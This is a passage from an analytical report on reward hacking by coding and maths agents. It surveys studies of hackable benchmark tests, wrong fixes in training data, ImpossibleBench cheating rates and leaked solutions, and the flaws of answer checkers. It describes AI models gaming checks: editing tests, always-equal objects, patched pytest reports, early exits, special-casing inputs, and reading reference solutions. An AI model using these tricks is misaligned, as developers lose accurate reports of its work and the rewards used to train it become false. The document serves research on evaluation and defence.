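| Claude Sonnet 5.5, three runs | 31 to 33 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference, three runs | 22 to 28 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rates differ between rows even though the tests are identical, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, just as Budde's index depends on the agent's costs as well as the measure. The rate also depends on the number of attempts. Across its three runs, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 35 different tasks, or 71 per cent. The third row is probably the closest to training, where the policy doesn't see the reference fix. The comparison is still rough, because the attacker saw tests that SWE-bench hides, and a policy in training gets many more than three attempts.

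The comparison with the reference changed the results considerably. Sonnet 4 got patches past the tests on 14 tasks, but on three of them its only passing patches were the reference fix itself, give or take a detail of style. Rajan's first version, from June 2026, lacked this check and gave a rate of 28.6 per cent, and papers that cite it still repeat figures of about that size. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference, 31 per cent of its passing "exploits" were the real fix. It labelled one of them a "minimal true fix". If a bug needs only a two-line change, the shortest way to pass the tests may be to do the job. (The model may also have memorised some of these fixes, which are public.)

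A patch that behaves differently from its reference isn't necessarily wrong. Rajan's scripts follow a method from *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), which compared 877 passing patches with their references. Wu and colleagues report that 260 of these patches behaved differently from their references on some input. People then examined 77 of the 260 and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Undecided cases are usually the largest category when the task description doesn't cover the input. For this reason, the last column of the table is safer. The 49 tasks also come from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

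### Wrong fixes in training data

Because an attacker looks for holes on purpose, Rajan also examined work that developers had used for training. The SWE-smith project, which makes tasks by inserting bugs into working code, released 5,016 trajectories (records of an agent's attempts) used to train an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The project had kept each trajectory because its patch passed the tests. The tests therefore determined what the model would learn to imitate, although they didn't provide a reward in the strict sense.

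Rajan set aside patches identical to the reference fix and ran 873 of the others, one per task. Of these, 530 behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 169 (19.4 per cent) did so on a case that the issue describes. A model reviewed the 169 and classified 60 as wrong fixes (6.9 per cent of the 873), 91 as harmless differences, such as the order of items in a list, and 18 as unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent had followed the issue more closely than the reference did.

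The rate depends a good deal on the reviewer. A second model, which did not see the first model's verdicts, agreed that 56 of the 60 patches were wrong and called 32 more wrong, so the rate is 6.4 per cent if both models must agree and 10.5 per cent if either is enough. No person labelled any of the cases. The rate for all the released data would be slightly lower, since about 7 per cent of the patches Rajan extracted matched the reference exactly.

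Many of the wrong fixes look like ordinary carelessness. One loaded only 400 of the 589 language definitions it should have, and another dropped the security checks from a login service. Others are harder to explain that way, such as a patch that recognised the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table. In two other public training sets, the same procedure found wrong fixes in 5.4 per cent of 485 patches and 2.3 per cent of 384. These rates are far below the attackers', presumably because the agents were mostly trying to fix the bug. Reinforcement learning might produce more wrong fixes, since it rewards any patch that passes the tests.

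Weak tests might also inflate the scores of published models, and Rajan looked for this in 134 submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboard. The submissions' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in its first run than on other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. The gap appeared in 130 of the 134 submissions, but they all attempted the same 49 tasks, so their agreement adds little evidence. The hacked tasks may also be easier for models in general, because an attacker can hack only tasks that it can pass, and other models can probably pass those too. When Rajan compared the hacked tasks only with others that Sonnet 5.5 could pass, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09). It became significant again when all three attacker runs were pooled (p = 0.014), but 35 of the 39 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 ever passed were hackable.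 That leaves only four tasks for comparison, so the leaderboard is weak evidence that bad tests raise models' scores.

### Looking again at code that passed

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) audited passing runs by recent models on five benchmarks. An agent splits the task's instructions into separate requirements, looks for one that the passing code may have missed, and writes a test for it. The test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the audited code fails it. A second agent then checks that the instructions ask for the tested behaviour. The audit starts from the instructions because tests based on the reference solution alone would also check its author's incidental choices, such as the wording of an error message, and fail honest work that differed.

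They refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing runs, or 34.4 per cent. The rate was 7.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 29.2 per cent on its successor, SWE-bench Pro. On DeepSWE it was 43.5 per cent, even though that benchmark's developers wrote their own tests to avoid the weaknesses of tests inherited from old projects.

Rajan also audited DeepSWE and called only 12 of 1,344 passing patches wrong, or 0.9 per cent. The models and runs were different, but that hardly explains so large a gap. Of the 1,344 patches, 542 (40 per cent) departed from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions, which is close to the *TestJack* rate. Two models screened those 542 and both flagged 47 as wrong. A stricter review confirmed 12 of these, called 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. The two audits may therefore have found discrepancies at similar rates but differed on which ones mattered.

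Rajan describes the lower figure as a minimum. The higher one depends on how strictly an agent reads the instructions, and there is reason for some caution. To save money, Yao and colleagues also tried running the tests they had written for one run on other runs of the same task. Their full audit confirmed only about half of the resulting refutations, which they attribute mainly to ambiguous instructions. As with a loosely worded contract, someone has to settle what the instructions require before judging whether the code meets them.

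*TestJack* and the attacker audit also measure different things on SWE-bench Verified. Sonnet 5.5 could hack more than half of the sampled tasks when told to, while 7.6 per cent of GPT-5.6's passing runs were actually failures when it was trying to solve the task. A hole in a test suite may do little harm until something searches for it, as training does.

Checkers for command-line tasks, such as setting up a server, also accept wrong work. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, told three models to pass the checker without doing the task and did not let them read its code. The models did this on 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16 per cent. A language model decided which passing runs were cheats, and the researchers found no false alarms when they checked 49 of the tasks by hand. One task asked for a virtual display with three screen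 resolutions, and an agent replaced the command that lists the resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines. The 16 per cent covers more than the other rates do because it includes tricks like this, not just code that passes because the tests check too little.

The rate also depends on how researchers count tasks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports the same 3,632 cheating runs but counts 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, or 22 per cent. Both counts include 238 tasks from the SETA collection, but the number from the Terminal-Bench family of benchmarks rises from 85 to 171, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers merged overlapping tasks.

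### Larger programs have more room for error

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a visible test suite that checks features one at a time and a suite, hidden from the agent, that checks them in combination. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The instructions require the combinations, so a correct program should pass both suites.

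Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates never exceeded 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 for programs over 25,000 lines, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the 90th-percentile gap, a measure of the bad cases, grows by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

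Their explanation is that features can interact in far more ways than there are features. Ten features form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a suite with a few tests per feature covers a shrinking share of what can go wrong as features are added. Tirole's point about the cost of describing every contingency applies here, and the number of pairs alone grows roughly with the square of the number of features.

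The gap measures how much the visible tests overstate the quality of a program, whatever the reason. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs, which is clearly gaming. But a program whose parts work separately and fail together may just have bugs, as programs written by people often do.

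Even a test suite that covered every combination would miss some of what a developer wants. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to adopt them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written patches that their projects had adopted. Some of the rejected patches didn't work properly, and others worked but were badly written. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

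### Tests that reject right code

Tests also reject correct code. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experienced engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. They found that 59.4 per cent had faults that made the task extremely difficult or impossible, even for a capable programmer. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8 per cent, they checked for functions that were not in the task description.

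One task is to make a program-diagramming tool take account of type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution fails if it uses a different name. Another task describes one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three, because the developers had fixed all three at once.

OpenAI picked these 138 tasks because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4 per cent rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the overall rate would be about 16 per cent. In its own small check, METR found that the tests rejected a valid patch on only 1 of 27 issues.

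OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 because its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken. AI agents working with a researcher had flagged 200 of the 731 tasks, and human engineers had flagged 249. Most of the faults again made good work fail. Tests that let incomplete work pass were the main fault in 4.1 per cent of tasks according to the agents and 9.4 per cent according to the engineers.

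These figures are consistent with the *TestJack* results. An audit of code that passed can only find tests that are too lenient, while OpenAI's first audit looked at tasks that its model kept failing, where tests that are too strict would naturally turn up. Developers also have more reason to investigate a wrongful rejection, which shows up as a failure, than a wrongful acceptance, which looks like success. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 faults that its researchers found in their own checkers, 24 of which rejected right work and 2 of which accepted wrong work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case.

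### What each error does to the contract

When a test suite accepts wrong code, the principal rewards the agent for correct code it didn't receive, much as the power plant pays for low-ash coal when the mine delivers high-ash coal. The agent can also lose the reward despite doing what the agreement asked, if the tests reject correct code over a requirement that nobody wrote down.

The second error, rejecting correct code, never rewards bad work directly, but it can still distort training because GRPO compares candidates with one another. Suppose a policy writes four correct solutions to the type-hints task. Three use other function names, and the fourth uses `get_annotation` because the policy saw the published fix in its earlier training. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which gives the fourth candidate an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The update discourages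 three good solutions and reinforces recall of the published one. In Baker's terms, the tests have put a positive weight on an activity with no value. If no candidate uses that name, the policy learns nothing from the task.

OpenAI found evidence of this recall in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later release of the software had added that parameter.

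An overly strict test can also create one of Baker's bad states, a task on which only a trick earns a reward.

Wu and colleagues point out that, for a fixed set of patches, adding a test can only shrink the set that passes, and it may remove good patches along with wrong ones. When the developers of SWE-ABS added machine-written tests to SWE-bench Verified, the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required some peculiarity of the reference fix and had to be revised or removed. Checkers that models write from scratch can be stricter still. *Veritas* (2026) reports that its own system for generating checkers rejected more than half of the reference solutions on 33 command-line tasks, although the benchmark's official checkers err mostly by accepting wrong solutions.

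Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, define a valid task as one where every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. In trying to make the tasks complete contracts in this sense, they repaired or removed 480 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks, in a review that took their engineers 404 hours. By their classification, 403 of the 480 had faults that make correct solutions fail, while 56 had tests that were too weak or instructions that gave away part of the answer. Rajan then attacked 100 of the 642 remaining tasks. On 23 of them, the attacker's patch passed the task's tests but failed an additional test that the reference solution passed. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but consisted of a table with 16 entries, one for each query in the tests.

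## What happens when the agent can change the tests or stop them running?

The 16-entry table that passed the tests in SWE-bench Pro V2 exploited what those tests left out. The tests ran as their developers had written them, and the table handled the queries they contained. If an agent can change the tests or interfere with the program that runs them, the result itself can be false.

In Hart's example, a coal mine that delivers high-ash coal exploits a gap in the contract, which the plant could close by limiting ash in the next one. But if the mine's staff could also adjust the scale that weighs the coal, they could collect payment for coal they never delivered, however carefully the plant defined "pure" or any other term.

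Hart's contract relies on a court that neither party runs. For a coding agent, the tests play the role of the court, and they are often in the folder where the agent works. This is because programmers change tests as a normal part of their work, and a test has to run the agent's code to check it. Grossman and Hart's idea that the owner decides whatever the contract leaves out is of little use for most of RLVR, but it fits file permissions rather well, since whoever can write to the test file decides what passes.

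### What tampering does to Baker's arithmetic

Tampering can replace special-casing in the three-activity example. The developer still values core behaviour and edge cases equally and nothing else, so d = (1, 1, 0). Suppose a unit of effort spent on tampering raises the measure five times as much as a unit spent on core behaviour. Then y = (1, 0, 5), d·y = 1 and y·y = 26. The best bonus rate falls to 1/26, and the share of the attainable surplus is 1 ÷ (2 × 26), or about 2 per cent, compared with a quarter when the agent could special-case but not tamper. At a rate of 1, the agent puts five times as much effort into tampering as into core behaviour, and the surplus is −12.

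Adding more tests does almost nothing to prevent tampering. An agent that disables the whole suite earns the reward for every test in it, so a new edge-case test that doubles the possible score also doubles the reward for tampering.

| Situation | y | Best rate | Share of attainable surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering possible | (1, 0, 5) | 1/26 | 1.9% |
| Edge-case test added, tampering still possible | (1, 1, 10) | 1/51 | 2.0% |
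| Tampering blocked, no new test | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 50% |
| Tampering blocked and edge-case test added | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 100% |

The factor of five is invented, and a pass/fail checker doesn't scale its reward with output. Tampering is probably so powerful in training because one trick that makes every test pass may work on all problems, including those the policy cannot solve. A lookup table, by contrast, has to be rewritten for each problem.

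### Ways to get a false result

The crudest method is to delete a failing test or change the result it expects. An agent can also leave the test file alone and interfere with the testing process. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied three methods of this kind in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They work because pytest, a common program for running Python tests, runs the submitted code and loads configuration files submitted with it. An agent can return an object that counts as equal to anything, so a wrong answer matches the expected one. It can also change how pytest reports results, so failures appear as passes, or end the run early.

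The early exit works because some checkers look only at a program's exit status, a number returned when the program ends, with zero meaning that nothing went wrong. If the submitted code ends the whole run with a status of zero before the first comparison, no test can fail, and the checker gives the full reward. Similarly, if a contract paid a builder in full unless an inspector reported a defect, the builder could collect full payment by locking the inspector out.

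Hu and colleagues wrote a second, strict checker that reverses this rule. It calls the submitted function in a separate process and compares the returned value, as text, with the expected one. If no value comes back, the submission fails. They counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of the three mechanisms, passed the leaky checker and failed the strict one. The presence of a mechanism was not enough evidence, since code for an early exit might never run or might accompany a correct solution.

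They then trained four open-weight models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on hard programming problems, using the leaky checker to set the reward. When the models' standing instructions described the three mechanisms, the pass rate on the leaky checker rose while the rate on the strict one stayed near zero. Forbidding the mechanisms delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it.

Locking the test files doesn't prevent early exits or always-equal objects, because an agent can put both in the solution file, which it is supposed to edit. However, tampering doesn't always help an agent pass. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) found that one of its models tampered with tests in 3.69 per cent of runs and with the scoring program in 8.25 per cent, and those runs passed less often than average.

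### Tests that no correct program can pass

Counting cheats usually requires someone to judge whether each pass was honest. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making the tests contradict the task description, so any pass must violate the description. Its "one-off" tasks change one expected result; for the leap-year function, the expected answer for 2024 might become "no". Its "conflicting" tasks keep the original test and add one that contradicts it, so the function would have to return both "yes" and "no" for 2024.

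Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests for 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered test suite that passed with the reference fix or with no fix at all. They could not run this check on LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions. The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with a list of failures after each submission. Their instructions were to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test contradicted it, and not to modify the tests.

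GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, nevertheless passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. It passed 2.9 per cent (3 of 103) of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. The type of task may not explain the whole difference, because the models had tools for searching and editing files on SWE-bench but not in the main LiveCodeBench runs.

Zhong and colleagues found four kinds of cheating:

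- changing the tests;
- redefining comparison, as when GPT-5 wrapped an error code in an object that counted as equal to any string;
- recording extra information, such as the number of times a test had called the function, in order to return different answers to the same question;
- special-casing the test inputs.

An agent can falsify the test results by changing the tests or redefining comparison, or it can leave the tests intact and fit its program to them by counting calls or special-casing. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79 per cent of their cheats, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14 per cent of theirs. A single cheating rate combines these methods even though they need different fixes.

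Prompt wording greatly affected how often models cheated on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts, all of which forbade changing the tests. The loosest told the model to implement the description and pass all the tests, and the next loosest left out the requirement to pass. Under both, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85 per cent of the problems. The strictest told the model to stop if it found a flawed test and not to write code to fit that test. GPT-5's rate fell from 92 per cent to 1 per cent, but o3 still cheated on 33 per cent. Wording mattered much less on SWE-bench, where moving from a loose prompt to the strict one reduced GPT-5's rate on conflicting tasks from 66 to 54 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 per cent.

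Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, possible tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and worked well against Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it did not stop models from special-casing or redefining comparisons. Letting models resubmit after a failure raised the honest pass rate, averaged over all the models, from 80 to 83 per cent, but it also raised the cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33 to 38 per cent.

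Zhong and colleagues also let the models submit a fixed phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and o3's from 49 to 12, though the effect on Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The flag gave the models something like the outside option that a policy lacks in training. To get the same effect in RLVR, a developer would have to reward correct flags. If the checker rewards only passes, a flag earns 0, and the update makes flagging less likely whenever another candidate in the group cheats successfully.

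### Editing the test or editing the problem

Countdown-Code, the number puzzle that Khalifa and colleagues built, can measure tampering exactly while a model is still in training, whereas ImpossibleBench measures finished models. The policy receives two files and may rewrite both. The solution file contains the given numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the test file contains the check. The proxy reward depends only on the test file's result, while the true reward depends on the original numbers and target. The policy can therefore get the proxy reward without the true reward only by changing the test or the problem.

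Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open-weight models by reinforcement learning alone. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle. So a leaky checker does not always produce cheating, at least in small models trained for a limited time.

The researchers then took models that had not cheated and trained them to imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, before repeating the reinforcement learning. Following common practice, they had kept every solution that earned the proxy reward. About 1.2 per cent of these, or fewer than 200, were cheats, which o4-mini had produced without encouragement. The models still cheated very rarely when reinforcement learning began, but the rate in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B climbed to between 80 and 90 per cent during training and exceeded 96 per cent in the final evaluation.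 Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, although it was trained on the same examples.

The cheating examples seem to have been responsible. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them from the imitation data and retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its cheating stayed near zero and its true reward rose to about 0.78.

Different models tampered with different files. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been trained to imitate o4-mini, removed the check from the test file in nearly all its cheats. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned from the reward alone, never edited the test file. Instead, it changed the target to a number it could reach in about 60 per cent of its outputs. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the difference to the imitation data. That is plausible, since o4-mini's cheats included altering the check, but the two models also differ in size.

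Editing a test breaks the measurement, whereas changing the target leaves the test working. The expression does equal the number in the file, but the developer asked for a different number. Grossman and Hart's printer could similarly change an order for 10,000 books to 500 and deliver 500 perfect copies, which would pass an honest inspection.

A developer who locked only the test file would therefore stop the larger model's method but not the smaller one's. Comparing the two files with the originals would catch both methods, because each model is supposed only to fill in the expression. This comparison is less useful in ordinary programming tasks, where an agent can hide an early exit in code it was asked to write.

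### Current models and leaked answers

Most measurements of 2026 models concern a different kind of cheating, in which the agent reads an answer left within its reach. Locking the tests does not prevent this, because the agent does not change them. In Baker's terms, it resembles tampering because it raises the score on tasks where the agent may have done no useful work.

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) confirmed deliberate cheating on 24 per cent of the SWE-bench Pro tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 passed, 73 per cent of those that Claude Fable 5 passed and 68 per cent of those that GPT-5.6 Sol passed. For two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 11 per cent and zero. Much of the cheating consisted of finding the real fix in the project's version history. Luo and colleagues did not hold access to that history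 constant, so they do not credit the fall to better-behaved models.

Researchers can control what an agent has access to by planting shortcuts themselves. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added shortcuts to text-based games and automatically recorded when an agent used one. The 12 models did so in 17.2 per cent of trajectories on average, but the rate depended heavily on the shortcut. Agents exploited a bug in the game's code in 34.8 per cent of trajectories, read an opponent's instructions in 17.5 per cent and read a hidden solution in 12.7 per cent. The shortcut closest to tampering was editing the opponent's instructions, which agents did in only 3.8 per cent of trajectories, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for most of those. Models may exploit a flaw in the rules more readily than they alter something that isn't theirs, but the shortcuts were in different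 games, which could also explain the difference.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 command-line tasks. They put the reference solution and the tests in a folder named "admin" and logged every access. They also varied the warning in the prompt, from no warning to a ban on reading that folder.

| Model | No warning | "Avoid" any hacking vulnerability | Hint of an information leak | Ban on solution and test files | Ban on the folder by name |
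|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The researchers consider the general warning in the second column the most realistic, because a developer who knew about a leak would remove it. The warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models and failed with Gemini.

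The rates in the first column are harder to interpret. The researchers describe a note in the folder as a sign that agents should not explore it, but the note identifies the contents as reference solutions and test files without prohibiting access. An agent that opens the files while looking around its workspace has therefore broken no stated rule, and the log does not record whether it used what it read. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The log also misses any cheating that does not involve the planted files.

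In both of these studies, agents took the planted shortcuts more often on harder tasks. But on ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. This is probably because the two kinds of cheating relate differently to honest work, as in Budde's version of Baker's model. Reading a solution replaces honest work, so it saves the most effort on hard tasks. To get past one contradictory test, a model usually has to solve the rest of the task first, so being able to do the honest work makes this cheat easier.

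### Is a pass a breach when the instructions conflict?

Every pass on ImpossibleBench counts as a cheat, but whether it breaches the instructions depends on the prompt. The loosest prompt was to follow the description and pass all the tests, which is impossible because the two conflict, so a model that does either one breaches half of the instruction. Commercial contracts often include a clause specifying which document prevails in such a conflict. The strictest prompt works like one of these clauses and also includes an instruction to stop and explain the conflict.

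It might even be reasonable for a model to prioritize the tests over the task description. OpenAI's reviewers found that many tests in SWE-bench Verified depend on details missing from the description. A model trained on similar tasks would have earned more reward by treating the tests as the better guide to what the developer wanted.

This defence is much stronger for one-off tasks than for conflicting ones. A developer could conceivably want 2024 to be an exception to the leap-year rule, so adding a special case might be a strained but sincere reading of the request, but nobody could want a function that answers both "yes" and "no" for 2024. GPT-5's 54 per cent on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks is therefore harder to excuse than its 76 per cent on the one-off tasks. Editing the tests is a breach in both cases, because the instructions forbade it.

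Recent Claude models have mostly cheated in the more excusable way. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three of them on the impossible LiveCodeBench problems, with a test file they could edit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7 per cent, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8 per cent and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7 per cent. All the passes were on one-off problems and relied on special-casing. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran ImpossibleBench on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and found cheating rates of 78 to 100 per cent. The models may differ less than these figures suggest, given how much the prompt and the choice of tasks changed GPT-5's rate.

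Ghosh then added one sentence to the prompt: "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." On the same 60 one-off problems, Sonnet's cheats fell from 22 to 1. This drop would be expected if the model had mostly been filling a gap in its instructions, although Ghosh cautions that the model expecting to be caught could also explain it. When Ghosh asked for a final report after each of 55 cheats, the models named the special case every time. Sonnet and Opus had never mentioned it without being asked. A checker that scores only test results would have rewarded all 55 cheats, so the disclosures would not have affected training.

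Explicit instructions can have gaps too. In one Terminal Bench run, the prompt prohibited GLM-5.2 from reading the content of the admin folder. The model had already run the solution and test scripts in that folder, and it reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading them but not running them.

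## Can an answer checker be satisfied without solving the problem?

Mathematics looks safer than code because the policy submits text, a program it can't reach compares the final answer with a stored one, and there are no test files to edit. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* states that the checker is exact in both mathematics and code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, cites an earlier paper that calls exact answer matching unhackable. In Baker's terms, the claim is that the measure and the value point in almost the same direction. The evidence on test suites rules that out for code. The claim is much closer to the truth for mathematics, as long as the checker is good and the developer wants right answers rather than sound reasoning.

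### From a page of working to a verdict

An answer checker first finds the final answer, usually by looking for a marker that the prompt asked for, such as a box drawn in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics. It then normalises the answer by removing spaces, dollar signs and other formatting, and compares the result with the reference answer. Simple checkers only compare the two as strings of characters. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested a checker that also compares them as numbers if the strings differ and, if that fails too, uses an algebra program to test whether the two expressions are equal.

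Errors can enter at each step. The examples below are simple, and a given checker will make only some of these mistakes.

| Step | Reference | The output ends with | Deserves the reward? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the answer | 12 | "The answer is 10, 11, 12 or 13" | no | accepted, if the checker looks for 12 anywhere |
| Find the answer | 12 | "So there are 12 ways", with no box | yes | refused, if the checker reads only boxes |
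| Normalise | 1/2 | "1/2." | yes | refused, if the full stop survives |
| Compare strings | 1/2 | "0.5" | yes | refused |
| Compare numbers | 10,000 | "10,001" | no | accepted, if the tolerance is 0.01 per cent |
| Test equality | 1,591 | "37 × 43" | no | accepted |

The last row requires no mathematics from the policy. If the question is "What is 37 × 43?", the policy can answer "37 × 43", and a checker that tests only for equality will reward it. The developer can require the answer to be a plain number, but that rule would reject a correct answer of √2 on another problem.

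The tolerance error comes from one of Xin's four checkers, which allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. It therefore rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. For a reference of a million, it would accept any answer within 100. The other three checkers never accepted an answer that was off by one.

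### Right answers refused

Xin measured how often checkers reject correct answers, without needing anyone to judge the answers. The method rewrites 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break, so any rejection is an error. The four checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewrites they were designed to handle. Two settings of one popular library, math-verify, disagreed on half of all the pairs. Under its default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the failures.

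Policies produce stray full stops less often than this test did, so the rates for real outputs are lower. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on a strong open model's answers to problems from four training sets, using GPT-4o's labels as the ground truth. More than 99 per cent of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but they accepted only 86 per cent of the right answers on average, and 78 per cent on the hardest set. For example, they did not treat 3 hours and 180 minutes as equal. They accepted a smaller share of the right answers from stronger models, which solve more of the problems whose answers are complicated to write down.

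Gupta and Joshi collect further error rates. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, one study's rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. Another study audited 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5 per cent were right. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of right answers and the second is a share of rejected answers. Suppose a policy gets 80 problems out of 100 right, and the checker rejects a tenth of the right answers and all of the wrong ones. It then rejects 8 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 29 per cent of its rejections are mistakes. That share rises as the policy improves, even if the checker stays the same.

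When a checker rejects correct answers, the policy can also learn to get its answers accepted without getting better at mathematics. Gupta and Joshi mention a policy that switched to Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English, and policies that learned to append a box so that math-verify would read their answers. Adding a box is harmless, but in Baker's terms it raises the measure and has no value of its own. It can also make progress look larger than it is. The survey reports that the choice of extraction method alone can change a model's score on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

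### Right answers from wrong working

A checker can accept an answer that did not come from the reasoning written above it. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing earns the reward a quarter of the time. Answers to competition problems are harder to guess. In the American AIME contest, they are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different guesses would include the right one about 6 per cent of the time.

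Language models do far better than that without any working. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, made a small model give only a final answer and looked at its 64 likeliest candidates. On four benchmarks, the right answer was among them for 33 to 73 per cent of problems. The researchers consider memorised answers a likely contributor. Four annotators had also gone through the same model's full solutions and found six kinds of flaw in solutions that ended with the right answer. Some examples:

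- cancelling the two sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4;
- finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|;
- checking a formula for n = 1 and declaring it true for every n;
- jumping from confused working straight to the right result, which the researchers call a miracle step.

On problems with miracle steps, the right answer was among the 64 candidates 83 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other kinds of flaw. That fits the idea that the model already had the answer and wrote the working around it. The most common flaw, ignoring a precondition, was less serious. An example is dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero, for which many teachers would take off only one mark.

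Estimates of how often right answers come with flawed reasoning vary with the model and the problems. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found flawed reasoning in 26 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's right answers, as judged by Claude, and *FAPO* (2025) puts the share at 20 to 40 per cent across several models. The models in both papers are now old. Mang and colleagues tested stronger ones on 32 problems. GPT-5 got 29 right, 4 of them with flawed reasoning, and o4-mini got 25 right, 12 of them with flawed reasoning. The rates in this test probably overstate the problem, because the researchers had picked questions that their small model got right only by unsound methods.

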